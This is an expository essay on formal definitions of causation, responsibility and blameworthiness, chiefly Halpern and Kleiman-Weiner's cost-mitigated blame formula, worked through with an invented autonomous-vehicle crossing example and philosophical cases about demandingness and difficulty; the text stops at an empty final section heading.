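# Measuring an autonomous agent's blame for harm by the cost of avoiding it

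## Blame, causation and the models used to define them

Blameworthiness is the extent to which an agent deserves blame for an outcome, whether or not anyone blames it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over what it depends on. More recently, some computer scientists have tried to quantify it using a model of what the agent could have done and what would have followed. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed one such definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They calculate an agent's degree of blameworthiness from how much less likely another action would have made the outcome and how much more that action would have cost.

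One of their examples shows why cost matters to blame. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Tom would certainly have lived if Bob had acted, so Bob's inaction made as much difference to Tom's chance of dying as any choice could, but few people would blame him.

### Four questions about one death

Causation, harm, wrongdoing and blame are separate questions that can have different answers. Bob's inaction seems to have caused Tom's death, at least if causation depends on what would have happened had Bob acted. Tom plainly ended up worse off than he might have been, but whether Bob harmed him depends on the definition of harm. Most people would probably say that Bob had no duty to die for Tom, and if he did no wrong, it is hard to see what he would be blamed for.

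The answers can differ in other ways too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can cause an outcome without being the sort of agent who could be morally responsible for it. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may have had no reason to expect one. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done wrong without harming anyone.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, puts the usual conditions on responsibility for an outcome into a schema, which requires that the agent had control over the action, that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent believed some other action would have let it avoid being responsible. Beckers admits that the last condition is circular as stated, and definitions differ in how they fill it in. A definition could require the agent to believe that the other action would not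 have led to the outcome, or only that it would not have *caused* it. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame. He thinks a definition of blame also has to consider how bad the outcome was, whether it was better or worse than what it prevented, and what the action cost the agent.

Philosophers often interpret control as the ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged that interpretation in 1969 with a story in which Jones does something for his own reasons while Black stands ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of wavering. Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the dispute about free will and assume that agents have choices.

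An agent can meet the knowledge condition without having knowledge in the strict sense. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar in its place. Dorfman correctly believes that the powder is arsenic, but he has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not strictly *know* it, and this does not excuse him. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the case to introduce a disagreement over whether true belief is enough or the belief must also be reasonable. A formal account can therefore represent belief with probabilities and leave knowledge out.

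An excuse blocks blame for a wrong act, while a justification is a reason good enough to make the act not wrong. A case from the encyclopedia's entry can illustrate both. John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault (for example, because he threw away the manual unread or ignored the warning sign above the button). If he knew what the button did and pressed it to get Mary out of the path of a bullet, he has a justification. Bob's defence could be of either kind. Perhaps he was entitled to keep his life, or perhaps he ought to have given it up but could not be blamed for keeping it. A single number for blame is low in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which defence applies.

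Part of the demand for a computable definition comes from people who build machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention autonomous vehicles and argue that AI agents will need a way to evaluate moral responsibility. Beckers wants a definition that people can apply to an AI system's decisions and that the system can use in making them, for instance by trying to avoid responsibility for harmful outcomes. None of this requires the machine to be a moral agent. Beckers counts an action as under the system's control whenever it results from the correct operation of the program, a much weaker condition than free will. A high blame score for a delivery robot can therefore mean only that a better action was available at a tolerable cost. Whether anyone, such as the manufacturer or the operator, deserves blame in the full sense is a separate question.

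### Causal models and interventions

Any measure of this kind needs a way to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A structural causal model provides this through a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't. MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation for the fire is

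FF = max(L, MD)

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is

FF = min(L, MD).

Background factors such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind determine L and MD. The model takes these factors, called exogenous variables, as given, and one complete setting of them is called a context. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. If a volcano sets the forest alight, FF becomes 1, but that implies nothing about lightning or matches.

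To find out what would have happened without the match, we intervene by replacing the equation for MD with MD = 0 and leaving every other equation alone, then solve the model again. Suppose that in fact lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match. The interventions then give these results.

| Intervention | Either source is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | fire | fire |
| MD = 0 | fire | no fire |
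| L = 0 | fire | no fire |
| MD = 0 and L = 0 | no fire | no fire |

The modeller's choice of variables limits what can count as a cause. If a model of a fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. Halpern considers this a strength because it turns disagreements about causes into disagreements about which model better describes the world, and he thinks legal arguments already work this way.

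Bob's case needs three variables. Let A be 1 if Bob gives up his life and 0 if he does nothing. Tom's death is then 1 − A and Bob's death is A. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the same two equations for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. There A stands for pulling the lever, 1 − A for the five deaths and A for the single death. So the equations alone aren't enough to explain why saving Tom was too much to ask. The model also needs values for the outcomes.

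### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Perhaps the most common test of causation in injury cases is the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Bob's inaction passes this test. The forest fire shows one way the test fails. When either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, removing just one leaves the fire burning, so neither would count as a cause.

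In the other standard problem case for the but-for test, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the test.

Suzy differs from Billy in that her rock hit. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle cannot express this, because the throws play identical parts in it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, therefore uses two more variables, which he and Judea Pearl had introduced in earlier work. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. With ST and BT for the throws and BS for the shattering, the equations are

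SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = max(SH, BH).

In the actual case both children throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle breaks.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event would have prevented the outcome while some set of other variables, possibly empty, was held at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, or else throwing a rock and sneezing would together count as a cause. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with BH held at 0 (Billy's rock did not in fact hit), setting ST to 0 makes SH 0 and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because Suzy's rock still hits when BT is set to 0, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot save the bottle.

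The older Halpern–Pearl definition allowed the test to give other variables values they did not actually have, with further restrictions so that Billy's throw would not count as a cause. It gives the same result as the newer definition for the bottle, but the two differ on the forest fire when either source is enough to start it. Under the older definition, the lightning and the match are each a cause. Under the newer one, only the pair is a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern says he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

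Doing nothing can be a cause on either version, which matters for Bob. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday and the patient is still ill on Tuesday, the omission is a cause of the illness by the plain but-for test. But the hospital may employ 99 other doctors who did not treat him either, and their omissions pass the same test. Halpern's 2014 paper suggests either leaving the other doctors out of the model or ranking situations by how normal they are and considering only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them. Both remedies require judging who was supposed to act, and the same judgement would be needed in Bob's case if a crowd of bystanders could equally have died for Tom.

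### Judging before the act and after it

Causation depends on what happened, while blame seems to depend more on what the agent could foresee. An agent can be unsure both of the facts and of how the world works. For example, a doctor may not know that a patient has high blood pressure, or that a drug is dangerous for people who have it. An epistemic state represents both kinds of uncertainty as a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of a causal model (how the world works) and a context (the facts). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility function, which assigns a value to every complete way things could turn out.

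*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, illustrates the role of belief with a firing squad. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and he dies. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which is which. Before they shoot, each has a one in ten chance of being the killer. Inspecting the rifles reveals which marksman killed the prisoner and that the other nine did not.

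Which set of probabilities to use depends on the purpose. Halpern suggests the earlier ones for an agent deciding what to do and considering how much blame it would bear, and the later ones for an agent looking back on what has happened. A vehicle choosing between braking and swerving can use only the earlier ones. He adds that legal theories have used both, and also what the agent *ought* to have believed beforehand, so that a doctor who never looked up a drug's side effects cannot use his ignorance as an excuse.

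A measure built on the earlier probabilities has the same value whether or not the bad outcome occurs. Some philosophers would welcome that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that an act's consequences, even those the agent foresaw, add to the blameworthiness of deciding to do wrong.

### Chockler and Halpern's measures

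Causation is all or nothing, and that is what Chockler and Halpern set out to repair. Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. On the older definition of causation each of the eleven voters is a cause of his victory, just as each of his six voters would be if he had won 6–5. Yet a voter in the landslide seems less responsible for the result. They therefore define

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

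where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends directly on the event in question. An event that is not a cause gets 0. At 6–5 any one of the winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. At 11–0 five others would have to switch first, which makes the score 6–5, so each has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0 the figure is 1/501.

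The voters' degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They total 6 for the six winners at 6–5 and 11/6 for the eleven at 11–0. Halpern later called the definition naive and thought that 1/2^k, which halves responsibility with every extra change, might match intuition better in some contexts. He also cites experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado as some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original definition does, though later work found that people also consider how many different routes would make an event decisive. The landslide result depends on the older definition of cause. Under Halpern's 2015 version, any six of the voters at 11–0 are together a cause, and a single voter is only part of one.

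The degree of blame is the expected value of responsibility. One works out the agent's responsibility in every situation it considers possible before acting, multiplies each figure by the probability of that situation, and adds up. Chockler and Halpern do this for Suzy as she is about to throw, with four situations that she thinks equally likely:

- Billy's rock has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility would be 0.
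- Billy throws extra hard and the two rocks will hit together, which gives 1/2.
- Billy throws normally and her rock will arrive first, which gives 1.
- Billy does not throw, which again gives 1.

Her degree of blame is ¼ × (0 + ½ + 1 + 1) = 5/8. For a marksman in the firing squad who thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be loaded, the same calculation gives 1/10.

The responsibility measure also has uses that don't involve moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern describe using it to check computer systems. A component with responsibility 1 for the system's success is a single point of failure. If any one of three states would satisfy a requirement, each has responsibility 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of two.

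Neither formula includes a cost, so a man who let Tom drown because he couldn't be bothered to throw him a rope would get the same scores as Bob. Tom's death depends directly on what Bob does, so k is 0 and Bob's responsibility is 1. He was certain of it beforehand, so his degree of blame is also 1. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They say that judging whether Truman's use of the atom bombs was reprehensible would require looking at what else he could have done and what would have come of it. To tell Bob from the man with the rope, a measure has to compare the actions open to each of them and assign a cost to every action.

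## The Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition, step by step

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an agent's action with each action it could have taken instead. Each comparison produces a number between 0 and 1, and the largest is the agent's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome.

In this example, a delivery vehicle is approaching a blind crossing. It can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the outcome in question is that somebody gets hurt. The numbers are invented, and costs are in arbitrary units.

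| Action | Probability of injury | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.010 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.002 | 2 |
| Stop | 0.0005 | 10 |

### The probability difference

The probabilities come from an epistemic state. The probability that an action would lead to an injury is the total probability of the combinations of causal model and context in which it would do so. At the crossing, these combinations might fall into four groups.

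| Who is around the corner | Probability | Keep speed | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at risk | 0.990 | safe | safe | safe |
| Someone a slower vehicle would miss | 0.008 | injury | safe | safe |
| Someone only a stationary vehicle would miss | 0.0015 | injury | injury | safe |
| A cyclist who would ride into a stationary vehicle | 0.0005 | injury | injury | injury |

The probability difference, δ, is how much more likely the outcome is under the action taken than under a given alternative. With a for the action taken, a′ for the alternative and φ for the outcome,

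δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

Keeping speed rather than slowing raises the probability of injury by 0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008. Keeping speed rather than stopping raises it by 0.0095, and slowing rather than stopping raises it by 0.0015. If the vehicle slows, the difference from keeping speed counts as 0, because keeping speed would have made an injury more likely.

Since δ depends only on the two totals, it can be 0 even when the choice determined the outcome. Suppose a vehicle must pass a parked lorry on the left or the right, and a child is hiding on one side or the other with equal probability. Each action has a ½ probability of hitting the child, so δ is 0 whichever way the vehicle goes. If it hits the child, going the other way would have prevented that, but there was no way to know this beforehand. A score of 0 seems right for a measure based on what the agent could foresee.

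### Action costs

Some of a model's variables describe the burdens of acting, such as effort, time, danger or emotional upheaval. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these action-cost variables and leave the choice of them partly to the modeller, subject to two conditions. First, setting these variables to the values an action would produce must never raise utility, so no action can have a negative cost. Second, changing all of them must never give a higher utility than changing only some, so each variable can add to the cost but never reduce it. A modeller therefore cannot include the pleasure of driving fast as an action-cost variable to offset the danger.

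The cost of an action is the expected loss of utility through these variables:

c(a) = Σ P(s) × [U(w) − U(wₐ)].

Here s ranges over the combinations of model and context, w is the world as it turns out in s, and wₐ is the world that results from giving the action-cost variables the values they would have if the agent did a. Suppose stopping costs 5 on an empty road and 25 when another vehicle is close behind, and the chance of another vehicle is one in four. The expected cost of stopping is ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 25 = 10.

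This formula comes from the longer version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper. The AAAI proceedings version takes the absolute value of the utility in a single setting, which does not cover an agent that is unsure of the facts. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) also use expected cost when they restate the definition in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*.

The longer version is awkward too, because it can give an action a negative cost, which the conditions rule out. The context already determines what the agent does, so w may be a world in which the vehicle stops, and keeping speed would then be an improvement on w. This matters little in practice, because the blame formula uses only the difference between two actions' costs, so U(w) cancels. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, describe software that calculates these scores,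 and they take an action's cost to be its expected utility with the sign reversed. At the crossing, keeping speed has a cost of zero, and the other costs are measured relative to it.

### The balance parameter and the maximum

To turn extra cost into a reduction in blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner choose a number N larger than the cost of every available action. Friedenberg and Halpern call it the balance parameter. The mitigation factor is

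(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

and the degree of blameworthiness of a for φ relative to a′ is δ times this factor. The overall degree is the largest such product over all the alternatives:

db(a, φ) = max over a′ of δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

(In both versions of the paper, a remark after the definition prints the two costs in the wrong order. The definition itself has them as here.)

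With N = 12, the comparisons at the crossing come out as follows.

| Action taken | Alternative | δ | Extra cost of the alternative | Mitigation factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Slow | 0.008 | 2 | 10/12 | 0.0067 |
| Keep speed | Stop | 0.0095 | 10 | 2/12 | 0.0016 |
| Slow | Keep speed | 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| Slow | Stop | 0.0015 | 8 | 4/12 | 0.0005 |
| Stop | Either | 0 | none | 1 | 0 |

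The degrees of blame are therefore about 0.0067 for keeping speed, 0.0005 for slowing and 0 for stopping. Although stopping is the safest action, the score for keeping speed comes from the comparison with slowing, because slowing removes most of the risk at a fifth of the cost of stopping.

### Consequences of the formula

The mitigation factor is never more than 1, so the degree can't exceed the largest probability difference. At the crossing, this limits every score to 0.0095. It also means that blame doesn't increase when the alternative would have been easier than the harmful act. Someone who goes to great trouble to poison a rival gets the same degree as someone who does it without effort, although refraining would have saved the first person that trouble.

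Cost alone can never bring the degree of blameworthiness down to 0, because N is larger than every cost and so some fraction of δ always remains. The degree is 0 exactly when no alternative would have made the outcome less likely, so the action with the lowest probability of the outcome always scores 0, however much it costs. If Bob's life has a cost of 100 and N is 101, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is 1/101, or about 0.01. People who think Bob did nothing wrong would have to treat that as 0.

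A weak precaution can also score worse than no precaution. Suppose that at a different crossing, N is again 12. Keeping speed has an injury probability of 0.010 and no cost, slowing has a probability of 0.008 and a cost of 5, and stopping has a probability of 0 and a cost of 10. Stopping would cost 10 more than keeping speed, so a vehicle that keeps its speed scores 0.010 × 2/12, or about 0.0017. Stopping would cost only 5 more than slowing, so a vehicle that slows scores 0.008 × 7/12, or about 0.0047, which is nearly three times as high.

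It seems odd to blame the more careful vehicle more, since both vehicles faced the same three options. One could defend this by saying that a vehicle that has already given up 5 would not give up much more by stopping. The order reverses when N is above 30, so the choice of N can affect both how bad each action looks and which one looks worse.

### Choosing N

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider it somewhat subjective how much cost should reduce blame, and they expect N to depend on the situation. Each unit of extra cost lowers the mitigation factor by 1/N. Only the ratio of cost to N matters, so doubling N and all the costs leaves every score the same.

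That makes cases hard to compare. Suppose the cost of Bob's life is still 100, throwing a rope costs the other man 1, and δ is 1 in both cases. If N is 101 for both, Bob's degree is about 0.01 and the other man's is 100/101, or about 0.99, a contrast that Chockler and Halpern's measures could not express. But the largest cost in the second case is only 1, so N = 1.01 would be permissible there. The other man would then score 0.01/1.01, the same as Bob. To separate them, the modeller has to use the same N for both cases, or at least have a reason for using different values that doesn't come from the costs in each case.

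The vehicle shows the same sensitivity within a single case. Suppose N is 1000 rather than 12. The degree for slowing rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0015, since the extra cost of stopping now takes less than 1% off. Keeping speed rises to about 0.0094, and that score now comes from the comparison with stopping. (The switch happens at an N of about 53.)

If the vehicle also had a fourth option, turning back, with an injury probability of 0 and a cost of 100, then N = 12 would no longer be permissible, because N would have to be above 100.

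| Action | Three options, N = 12 | Three options, N = 1000 | Four options, N = 101 | Four options, N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.0067 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 | 0.0094 |
| Slow | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| Turn back | – | – | 0 | 0 |

At N = 101, the degree for slowing is 0.0015 × 93/101, or about 0.0014, nearly three times what it was with N = 12. Slowing is no riskier or more expensive than before, and stopping hasn't changed either. The score still comes from the comparison with stopping, since the comparison with turning back gives only 0.002 × 3/101, or about 0.00006. Turning back hardly counts as an alternative, but including it raises the blame for not stopping, purely because it forces N up.

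Fixing N in advance removes this effect. If the manufacturer had used N = 101 at every crossing, the degree of blame for slowing would have been 0.0014 with or without the option to turn back. A new option can still raise the degree if comparing with it gives the highest product. With N = 1000 throughout, adding the option to turn back raises the degree for slowing from 0.0015 to 0.0018 for this reason. That increase seems legitimate, because a safer action has become available and someone who sets N at 1000 has already decided that an extra cost of 98 is only a small excuse.

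A fixed N has to exceed the cost of anything the vehicle might ever be able to do, including wrecking itself. With an N that large, the costs of ordinary driving are almost irrelevant, and the measure gives little more than the probability difference. A single N for all situations may therefore be too large for delays of a few minutes to count.

One possible repair is to drop the requirement that N be larger than every cost, and to set the mitigation factor to 0 where it would otherwise be negative. N could then stay at 12 when turning back becomes possible, and the three original scores would not change. N would also have a plain meaning, the extra cost at which an alternative stops counting. Bob could get a degree of exactly 0. But this is a different definition, and unless N varied with the severity of the outcome, the cut-off would be the same for preventing a bruise as for preventing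 a death. Alternatively, the modeller could leave turning back off the list, just as one might leave the hospital's 99 other doctors out of the model, but then the score depends on who draws up the list.

In their experiments, Hammond and Belle scale utility to run from 0 to 1 and mostly use N = 1, which no difference in cost can exceed. For one trolley scenario they used N = 0.762, which is 1.1 times the highest expected utility of any action in it, so a new and better action could require a new N. Using N = 1 doesn't give the vehicle the fixed standard it needs, because its effect depends on how utility is scaled. If someone adds a far worse outcome to the model and rescales utility to fit it, all the existing differences in cost shrink while N stays at 1, which has the same effect as raising N.

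### Blame for a particular outcome

The formula gives the degree of blame for a particular outcome φ, and an agent can have very different degrees of blame for different outcomes of the same action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with another lever, which the agent does not pull. If the agent leaves it alone, six people die. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2.

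For the deaths of the five, δ is 0, because they would have died whatever the agent did. For the death of the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if pulling the lever costs nothing extra, the degree of blameworthiness is also 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the availability of a better action makes an agent blameworthy for an outcome only if the action is better in a way that affects that outcome. They think this fits legal practice, since prosecutors typically consider which outcomes a person is blameworthy for when deciding on charges.

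The agent's degree of blame also depends on how the outcome is worded. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the outcome φ to be any combination of events joined by "and", "or" and "not". The degree is again 0.8 for the outcome that all six people die, but 0 for the outcome that somebody dies. Both answers are correct, but an investigator who asked only about the second outcome would miss the person the agent could have helped.

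Other harms affect the score only if the modeller includes them in the costs. In the original trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider an agent who pulls the lever fully blameworthy for the one death. Leaving the lever alone would have prevented that death, so δ is 1, and the mitigation factor is also 1 as long as leaving the lever alone is no more costly than pulling it. This assumes the five deaths are not a cost of leaving it alone. If the modeller counts them as a cost of 5 and sets N at 6, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 1/6. Hammond and Belle's software is closer to this second calculation, because its costs include every outcome variable, and in their trolley problems those variables are people's lives.

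Many people will find a degree of 1 absurd for somebody who saved four lives on balance. In the longer version of their paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that others might prefer to say that the agent is *responsible* for the death but should not be blamed for it. They point out that English uses a few words, such as "blame", "responsibility" and "culpability", for many related ideas. Their measure covers one of these ideas and does not determine whether pulling the lever was wrong.

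### Praise

Praise requires a different calculation from blame. Suppose that no action costs anything, Bob does nothing, and Tom lives. Doing nothing made Tom's survival certain, while shooting him, which Bob could have done, would have made it impossible. Applied to this good outcome, the blame formula gives Bob a degree of 1, yet hardly anyone would praise him for Tom's survival.

Taking the maximum over alternatives is a problem because an agent could nearly always have done something terrible, and any ordinary behaviour looks good by comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare the act with a single default action, usually doing nothing or doing what people expect. If the default is doing nothing, Bob's δ is 0.

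Cost has to work in the other direction too, since people give more praise to a rescuer who risks his life. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first consider multiplying δ by a factor that grows with the extra cost of the act, but the product can then be greater than 1. With a₀ for the default action and M for a number that plays the part of N, they go on to suggest

δ + (1 − δ) × (M − c(a₀) + c(a)) / M

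for acts that cost more than the default. They want praise to rise towards 1 as the cost increases, but the formula as printed doesn't achieve this. Suppose that a rescuer raises somebody's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.7 at an extra cost of 30, and that M is 100. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15, and it gives more than 1 for any act that costs more than the default unless δ is already 1. Deleting the first M in the fraction would give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, which fits their description.

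Their full definition replaces the cost of the act with the lowest cost of any act that would have been at least as effective. A man who swims out to Tom when throwing a rope would have worked as well gets credit only for the effort of throwing a rope. Under this definition, an agent gets no praise for an outcome it didn't intend, although people can be blameworthy for accidents.

### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, and it does not appear in the blame formula. An agent intends an *action* if it had at least one other option and no other option had higher expected utility. To find out which *outcomes* the agent intended to affect, they ask what it would have done if its action had made no difference to those outcomes.

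In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail, and he doesn't care about Sibella. To complete the numbers, suppose that the bomb is certain to kill both and that Louis has a 20% chance of going to jail. Planting the bomb then has an expected utility of 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

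If Rufus were going to die whatever Louis did, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 60, so Louis would leave the bomb at home. He therefore intended to affect whether Rufus died. If instead Sibella were going to die whatever he did, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still plant the bomb, so he did not intend to affect whether she died. His degree of blameworthiness is still 1 for each death, because doing nothing would have saved both of them and cost him no more.

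The test has to allow for agents with several aims. Suppose Louis gets 50 units for each death, so that planting the bomb is still worth 60. If either Rufus's or Sibella's death alone were certain, doing nothing would be worth only 50, and he would still plant the bomb. If we tested each death separately, we would conclude that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if they were all certain to turn out as they would under the action. Here that set contains both deaths, because doing nothing would be worth 100 if both were certain.

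The next step identifies which result the agent intended. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend the patient to die, even if that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the intended result is the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent thinks possible. They admit that this is less convincing when success is unlikely. By this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 top prize, though it would be more natural to say that he hopes to win it.

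*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes the stronger criticism that, under this definition, an agent can intend results it cannot influence and can fail to intend the results that were its reasons for acting. The paper's own definition identifies the specific outcomes that gave the agent reasons to choose its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions.

Intention can also depend on an option the agent turned down. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who cares equally about schools and clinics and gets 1 unit of utility for each one he supports. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. Daniel chooses the first, which is worth 8, while the second is worth 6. If the five schools would be supported anyway, he would switch to the second programme, which would then be worth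 9. If the four clinics would be supported anyway, he would stay with the first. According to the test, he intended to affect only the schools.

Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the expected result that he intended to affect both the schools and the clinics, because it then takes both to change his mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose which alternatives to use in the test for intention, but not for blame, where the maximum is taken over every action available to the agent.

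## Why a costly alternative reduces blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let cost reduce blame because we do not typically blame people in Bob's position. This describes how people judge without explaining why, and without a reason it is hard to decide which costs should count or how much. Some philosophers would say that Bob had no duty to make so large a sacrifice. Others look at how hard the right act was, or at what failing to do it reveals about a person. Each explanation supports blaming Bob less, but they lead to different conclusions about other people.

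### The limits of duty

On the simplest explanation, Bob did nothing wrong, because morality does not oblige people to make every sacrifice that would help others.

Theories that oblige us always to do the most good conflict with the idea that a costly alternative reduces blame. The demandingness objection is that such theories require too much of us. McElwee, in *Demandingness objections in ethics*, a recorded talk, argues that the objection applies mainly to what a theory requires and only secondarily to how it ranks actions. Someone could think that dying to save five strangers is the best thing a person could do and still deny that anyone must do it. Similarly, a vehicle's designers could rank its actions by expected harm without requiring it always to choose the least harmful one.

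David Sobel's reply to the objection uses the case of Joe, who has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. People who say it would be too demanding to require Joe to give up a kidney are thinking of his loss, but if he keeps it, Sally suffers a bigger loss, her life. According to *Dimensions of Demandingness*, Sobel, Shelly Kagan and Liam Murphy have each argued that the objection depends on moral distinctions between types of cost that its supporters have not justified. The paper examines three sets of cases in which we do seem to draw such distinctions and concludes that each needs its own explanation. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) argues that the objection loses its intuitive force if we take it to be about welfare costs. It adds that it doesn't help to appeal to the unfairness of having to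 do more because other people do too little.

This is a problem for the formula, which measures cost as a loss of utility. For a given N, a loss of 30 reduces blame by the same amount whether Joe loses a kidney, a car or some of his savings. Perhaps Joe is allowed to keep his kidney because it is part of his body, however much or little he would suffer without it. In that case, the cost figure leaves out what excuses him. A modeller could assign kidneys a higher number to get the right answer, but that number would no longer measure how much worse off Joe would be.

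The argument from duty also supports a threshold. An agent bears no blame for failing to avoid a harm if avoiding it would have cost more than morality can require. Below that threshold, the omission is wrong, and the argument gives no reason to reduce the blame because the duty was costly.

### How hard it was to do right

Yet we often blame people less even when what they did was clearly wrong. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, compare Marcia and Thomas, who each promise to pick up a friend at the airport and don't turn up. Marcia had depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film he had already seen many times. Both are responsible for breaking their promise, but Thomas seems to deserve more blame.

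One explanation is that people deserve full blame only if they had a fair opportunity to do the right thing, and the harder the act, the worse the opportunity. Marcia could have kept her promise, but her opportunity was worse than Thomas's. A sceptic might reply that this only gives us a reason to go easy on Marcia, without reducing the blame she deserves. That may explain part of our reaction, but a stranger who heard both stories and had no intention of rebuking anyone would probably still think worse of Thomas.

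Coates and Swenson's own account builds on work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible agent must be able to recognise reasons and react to them. Marcia and Thomas both meet this minimum condition, since each would have left their flat for a million dollars or if it had caught fire. Coates and Swenson then consider how much the circumstances would have to change before each of them left. The smaller the change needed, the more responsible the agent. Presumably a modest reward would have persuaded Thomas, while Marcia would have needed something much bigger.

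Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that blame can depend partly on how difficult an act is and how much sacrifice it involves. She thinks even a fine-grained measure of how agents respond to reasons won't capture difficulty. This seems plausible, since two people might get up for the same reward even though one finds it far harder.

The formula can represent Marcia's difficulty if the modeller treats effort as a cost. Suppose that leaving the flat would cost Marcia 60 and Thomas 5, N is 100, and going would certainly have got the friend home. Marcia's degree of blameworthiness is then 0.4 and Thomas's is 0.95.

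The measure can also distinguish a hard task from one that is likely to fail. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, discusses a dying boy who wishes for his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and for his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. Neither wish comes true. The father could almost certainly have built the bonfire, so his δ is close to 1 and only the effort required reduces his blame. If the mother did her best, no other action would have made the home runs more likely, so her degree of blame is 0 even before considering cost.

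Some difficulties are harder to express as a loss of utility. McElwee, in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that psychological difficulty is a separate aspect of demandingness, not reducible to welfare costs. He uses it to explain, among other things, why people may sometimes favour their short-term good over their long-term good. Someone who keeps putting off painful dental treatment would be better off overall if he had it, so having it has no welfare cost on balance, but it is still hard. The formula can reflect this if the modeller treats pain and dread as action-cost variables and healthy teeth as an ordinary outcome, which the definition allows but doesn't require.

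### What a failure reveals

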